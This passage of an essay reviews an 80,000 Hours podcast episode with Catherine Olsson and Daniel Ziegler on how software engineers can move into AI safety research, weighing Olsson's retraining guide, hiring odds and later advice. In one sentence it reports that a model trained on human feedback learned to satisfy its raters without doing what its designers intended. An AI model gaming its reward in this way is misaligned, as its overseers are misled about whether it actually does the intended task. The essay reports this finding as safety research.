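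That success is also the basis of the main objection to the research. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and sales attract investment and competitors, which may leave less time to solve the harder safety problems. Ziegler's own views lend some support to this objection. He told Wiblin and Harris that good global coordination would make the technical problem easier, because researchers would have more time and would not be in a race. He and his colleagues also wrote that their 2019 work mattered for both capability and safety. Ziegler later helped to build GPT-3, which is harder to defend as safety research.

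One reply is that the method would have appeared soon anyway. Böhm and colleagues were using reinforcement learning to train a summariser on human evaluations at the same time, so the delay might have been short if OpenAI's safety team had abstained. But this argument reduces the credit as well as the blame, because the benefits of the method would have arrived almost as soon without Ziegler's team. His estimate of half a year was for how long a post would stay empty, not how long the research would have been delayed.

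The better case for the work is what the team learned from it. They found early that a model can satisfy its human raters without doing what its designers want, and they published this failure along with the method. That is useful safety research, but it is much less clear whether it outweighed the effect of making language models more commercially attractive. The hiring argument in the episode does not settle this.

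### Caring about safety inside a company

Wiblin also asked whether people who join these organisations to work on something other than safety do any good just by being there and having the right concerns. Ziegler thought they did. He said that the more people in an organisation were thinking about safety the better, even if they did not make the decisions, and that it helped for staff outside the safety team to respect its work. He still thought working on safety directly was significantly more valuable.

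Olsson said more bluntly that being part of an organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". A plan could be to take an unrelated project because it offered better mentorship, or to rise to a position where one could change how the organisation made decisions. She hoped people who chose the second plan would first learn which ways of making decisions lead to safe outcomes. She also distinguished what a company researches from what it releases, and said that even an ordinary software engineer on Google's cloud service could contribute to the procedures for deciding what was good to build and deploy.

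Olsson's position is more convincing, particularly for anyone worried about speeding up AI. An engineer who improves a company's products contributes to its progress from the first month, but may never affect its safety decisions. Ziegler's point is strongest when a company already has a safety team that needs allies, as his did.

### What Olsson and Ziegler did next

Olsson left Google Brain soon after the episode. In January 2019 she joined Open Philanthropy, whose funding causes include risks from advanced AI (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*). Part of her job was interviewing applicants for a fellowship that supports PhD students in AI. She later returned to technical research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was the first author of a 2022 paper on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the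 current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next.

Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI and then two at Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley. At Redwood he was the first author of a 2022 paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on examples designed to make it fail so that it becomes more reliable. He then led research on AI agents at METR, which he has since left. His career is one case against Gleave's warning about engineering jobs as training for research leads.

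At METR, Ziegler contributed to research on how well AI systems could do work like his own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and estimated the task length at which an AI system had a 50% chance of success. The 170 tasks included seven machine learning research projects that took a person eight hours each. The best system they tested, OpenAI's o3, reached about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. The AI agents performed more like the contractors, so an engineer who knew the project well still had a large advantage.

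Kwa and colleagues list Anthropic as Ziegler's employer, and the balance of skills there has since shifted. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Ziegler spent six weeks practising machine learning implementation for his OpenAI interview, a skill that now counts for less at Anthropic than it did. Anthropic sells these agents and adopted them unusually early, so other employers may be changing more slowly.

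## The recommended steps and whether others could follow them

Olsson wrote her guide for software engineers who wanted one of these jobs and did not know where to start. She thought they usually planned to study far too much. They needed only the skills a particular job requires, which she called the critical path, rather than everything that might be useful to study. She expected this path to be much shorter than it looked to outsiders.

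### The steps in the guide

The path was short partly because the entry requirements were high. In the guide published by 80,000 Hours, Olsson asked for a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, and enough skill to pass a software engineering interview at Google. Most of the jobs also required living in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Her requirements were the same whether or not a job involved machine learning, apart from a few months of study.

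OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and Ought all had openings that required no machine learning experience, so some readers could skip the study and apply at once. Ought was running experiments with people to see how Christiano's amplification idea might work, and it particularly wanted programmers who enjoyed compilers and functional programming.

For everyone else, the guide comes down to seven steps:

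1. Read about the daily work to see whether it appeals. Olsson suggested Rahtz's account of his eight-month reproduction.
2. Spend a few hours a week on a first course, such as fast.ai's "Practical Deep Learning for Coders" or Google's crash course.
3. Learn at work if possible, through a large company's internal training or by asking a manager for a fifth of the week to try machine learning on an existing project.
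4. Choose a subfield that a target team works in, read a few dozen of its key papers and reimplement the algorithms they rely on most. Olsson's 200-hour minimum applies to this step.
5. Send the study plan to the team and ask for comments.
6. Apply, and tell a large organisation which of its research areas are of interest, after checking that it has them.
7. If no safety team makes an offer, take a job that teaches relevant skills, or a one-year residency at a company such as Google, Facebook or Microsoft.

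For the fourth step, Olsson suggested deep reinforcement learning, defences against adversarial examples, interpretability (working out what a network has learned) or verification (trying to prove that a network behaves as intended). She did not think people needed to study safety at this stage, and expected them to learn more from well-known algorithms.

Olsson was optimistic about picking up machine learning at work. Many companies wanted to use more of it, so she expected many managers to allow this. Google engineers could spend part of their week on a project with one of the company's research teams. Olsson herself learned TensorFlow at Google Brain because the job required it. She barely knew it when she joined, though she had used an older library, Theano.

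Olsson emphasized the fifth step most and returned to it at the end of the interview. Only someone on the team can tell which topics a job really uses, and she imagined them replying that half or even two-thirds of a plan was unnecessary. She thought even a badly chosen target was better than none, since the people she most often saw fail had wanted to "get good at ML" in general, read a great deal and ended up unprepared for any particular job.

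This is good advice, but only a limited number of people can use it. The podcast had 15,000 subscribers by the end of 2018, according to 80,000 Hours' annual review (2019). If one in a hundred of them had sent a plan to OpenAI's safety team, each of its six members would have had 25 plans to read.

### Interviews, money and failed attempts

Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that OpenAI hired him mostly because he did well in the interview. His background only had to convince the team to interview him. After that he had to write reinforcement learning code quickly and get it to work, which is what he would do in the job.

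Olsson advised candidates not to claim knowledge they lacked, because interviewers would ask about it. She didn't think a gap would usually rule someone out. Few people had studied machine learning as undergraduates then, so nearly everyone arrived with what she called lopsided skills. Her own included fitting statistical models to neuroscience data. Ziegler thought candidates had to show they could get really good at something at least vaguely related to machine learning.

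Paying for full-time study was a harder problem. Wiblin suggested that listeners who could not afford it apply to Effective Altruism Grants, which might cover their living costs, "whenever it next opens". Someone without savings at the time would have had to wait or study in the evenings. Olsson's version of evening study was to give up all other hobbies for a month.

When Wiblin asked for stories of failure, Ziegler mentioned engineers who had got as far as trials on OpenAI's safety team and then given up. A listener thinking of resigning would most want to hear about someone who had made a sensible plan, carried it out and still been unable to find a job, but neither guest described such a person.

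### Whether most software engineers could do it

Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could move into similar roles. Olsson said she would "go out on a limb and say most". She thought the main obstacle was finding the time to retrain, and that machine learning was frustrating but not that hard.

This is plausible as a claim about what people could learn. Tom Brown, one of the more successful research engineers Olsson knew, had built websites at startups, and she thought his habit of trying things quickly had carried over well. Research code has to be easy to change and to check by reading, but it does not need the exhaustive tests that a commercial product does. Ziegler's experience also suggests that the necessary mathematics is limited.

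It is much less plausible as a claim about who could get hired. Olsson's benchmark was a Google interview, and Google would have little use for an interview that most programmers could pass. There were also very few jobs. Even OpenAI's growing safety team had hired only three research engineers in about half a year.

Wiblin expected many listeners to underrate themselves and pressed for signs that would reassure them. Ziegler could offer little beyond saying that a strong computer science background and some research experience had helped him. He had been unsure that he could make the move until he received job offers, so a lack of confidence is weak evidence of whether someone can succeed.

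### Luck, and the people nobody interviewed

Olsson brought up luck before Wiblin did. She said OpenAI would not have been hiring people with her skills if she had left her PhD in a different year, and she told struggling listeners not to assume they lacked ability. Ziegler agreed. He was able to spend a couple of months on the attempt and had a housemate to work with, and he expected most people to need somewhat longer than six weeks.

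Both also knew someone at OpenAI. Ziegler called Amodei's guidance "definitely essential", and Olsson had been able to write directly to Brockman. The guide's fifth step is meant to give people without such contacts the same advantage, though an email from a stranger is easier to ignore.

Wiblin saw the selection problem too, and said one ought to look at everyone who had tried the strategy, including those who failed. If a hundred people had copied Ziegler's six weeks, an interview with one who found a job would sound much the same whether ninety had succeeded or only five. Estimating the success rate would require counting the attempts, and Ziegler did not think many people had tried. The interview shows that the route was possible and explains how it worked, but it gives almost no information about the odds of success.

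Wiblin began and ended the episode by asking listeners to report any change in their career plans, so that 80,000 Hours could find out whom it had helped. There seems to be no published case of a career change credited to this episode. The 2018 review and its appendix describe seven people whom the organisation had influenced, and none of them mentioned the episode. This is only weak evidence that it had little influence, because the staff wrote most of both documents just a month after it came out. One of the seven, Habiba Islam, did credit the podcast, particularly an interview with Toby Ord, with helping her decide to take an administrative post at Oxford.

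Of the seven, Zac Kenton's case was closest to Ziegler's. He was a theoretical physics student who switched to AI safety. According to the 80,000 Hours appendix, he first came across effective altruism in the organisation's career guide. At a later advising session, staff introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. He went on to a research post at Oxford.

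Almost none of the most valuable career changes that 80,000 Hours had recorded happened without personal contact of this kind, which suggests that a podcast and a written guide were rarely enough on their own. But personal advice was limited. In 2018, 3,800 people signed up to the organisation's waiting list, and its staff advised 217.

### What employers wanted from 2019 to 2022

The podcast was encouraging more people to try technical AI research, but according to the same appendix, 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for recommending that work and recorded fewer moves into the field as a result.

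Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, often heard from software engineers who wanted to quit and apply for safety jobs. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, published on 29 November 2019, he called the bar "high, but not insanely so". He thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance at a top industry lab, and someone from a less prestigious employer at a top academic one.

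Carey suggested first spending a month trying to reproduce a paper from a safety workshop, and perhaps applying for internships at the same time. If that failed, the next options were an ordinary machine learning job, then a master's degree, and then three months of reproducing more papers before trying again. He thought spending six months this way was the right choice much more often than spending six months on mathematics. Olsson's suggestion of well-known algorithms seems better for a first project, since a learner can compare their code with other people's, while a workshop paper may have no public code.

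Carey's most useful addition is a point at which to stop. He said that someone who could not get an internship, a reasonably good machine learning job or a place on one of the world's top 50 master's programmes should consider that this career might not work out. They could look for other useful software work or earn money to donate. He also told people not to quit their jobs unless they could easily find another. Olsson's guide includes fallback options but no stopping point, and Ziegler had urged people to dive in "all the way" if they could.

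Ziegler read Carey's list and agreed with it. He added only that people should read a variety of papers and roughly reimplement a few, without trying to match the published performance. He had lost a week to PPO himself, which probably explains this advice.

By 2021 the shortage of engineers seemed to have got worse. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that year in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a lack of engineers was limiting the company's safety research, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. He explained that GPT-3 had let researchers run experiments on problems they could previously only make predictions about. These experiments required teams to write very large programs of their own, some millions of lines long.

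Jones proposed a new test of readiness, which was whether someone could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining. The only other firm requirement he could identify was being easy to get on with. Jones thought someone who knew the relevant mathematics could learn machine learning in the equivalent of a few months' full-time work, but stressed that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers".

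The replies to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* show how this shortage looked to people outside the field. A self-taught web programmer had spent four frustrating years trying to get into machine learning or AI safety. An engineer in Ukraine asked about working remotely and learned that Anthropic required people to come into the office. Another was raising a child and could only work part time from home. When Redwood Research offered a machine learning bootcamp, 500 people applied. Redwood expanded it from 20 to 30 places but still rejected 94% of applicants, including many it thought were very promising. Some commenters set up an online group for self-study.

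Both accounts can be true, because employers were short of people above a certain level and had few staff to train anyone below it. Olsson's group at Google Brain already had this problem. Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team did all hire self-taught machine learning engineers. But an employer's complaint that it cannot find enough engineers is not evidence that an average applicant will do well.

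In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. 80,000 Hours cited Jones as an example, so the note partly repeats the same evidence.

### Preparing for the job when AI writes the code

Later advice differs on how long the move takes. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends allowing about a year for study and job hunting, and looking for work through people more than job boards. Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, called his guide "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", though it also covers non-technical jobs. Both timelines are longer than Ziegler's. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* supports his choice to leave out original experiments, since it treats them as a late stage that many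 people could reach after being hired.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, goes further and tells experienced software engineers that they need not spend hundreds of hours on machine learning. They can take an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and make it run on millions, or find out why a set of safety tests keeps failing overnight. It suggests they start by fixing problems in the free software that safety researchers use, or by repeating a published experiment on a different model and posting the results. For those who want to learn more machine learning, it recommends materials from ARENA, a training programme for safety engineers. BlueDot wrote this for graduates of its own course and has an interest in encouraging them, but the tasks closely resemble those Olsson listed under ordinary software engineering in 2018.

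AI systems have changed the value of the other part of the route, the weeks spent turning papers into working programs. Anthropic's hiring managers give implementation less weight relative to judgement than they used to. A collection of reproduced papers is probably weaker evidence about a candidate than it was in 2018, because an AI agent can write much of the code. The exercise may still teach people to notice when a result is wrong, as Ziegler did when his entropy bonus had no effect, but they would have to do the debugging themselves even when handing it to an agent would be quicker.

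Some of the work is probably harder to hand over. Someone still has to decide what a safety test should measure and make sure its results can be trusted, and much of that is engineering.

How much preparation makes sense now depends partly on how soon AI outperforms people at most tasks. Qureshi summarises an interview in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, considered three possible timelines for this, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades. On the shortest, a year of retraining would take up about half the time available, which is a strong reason for an experienced engineer to apply for jobs that don't require retraining first.
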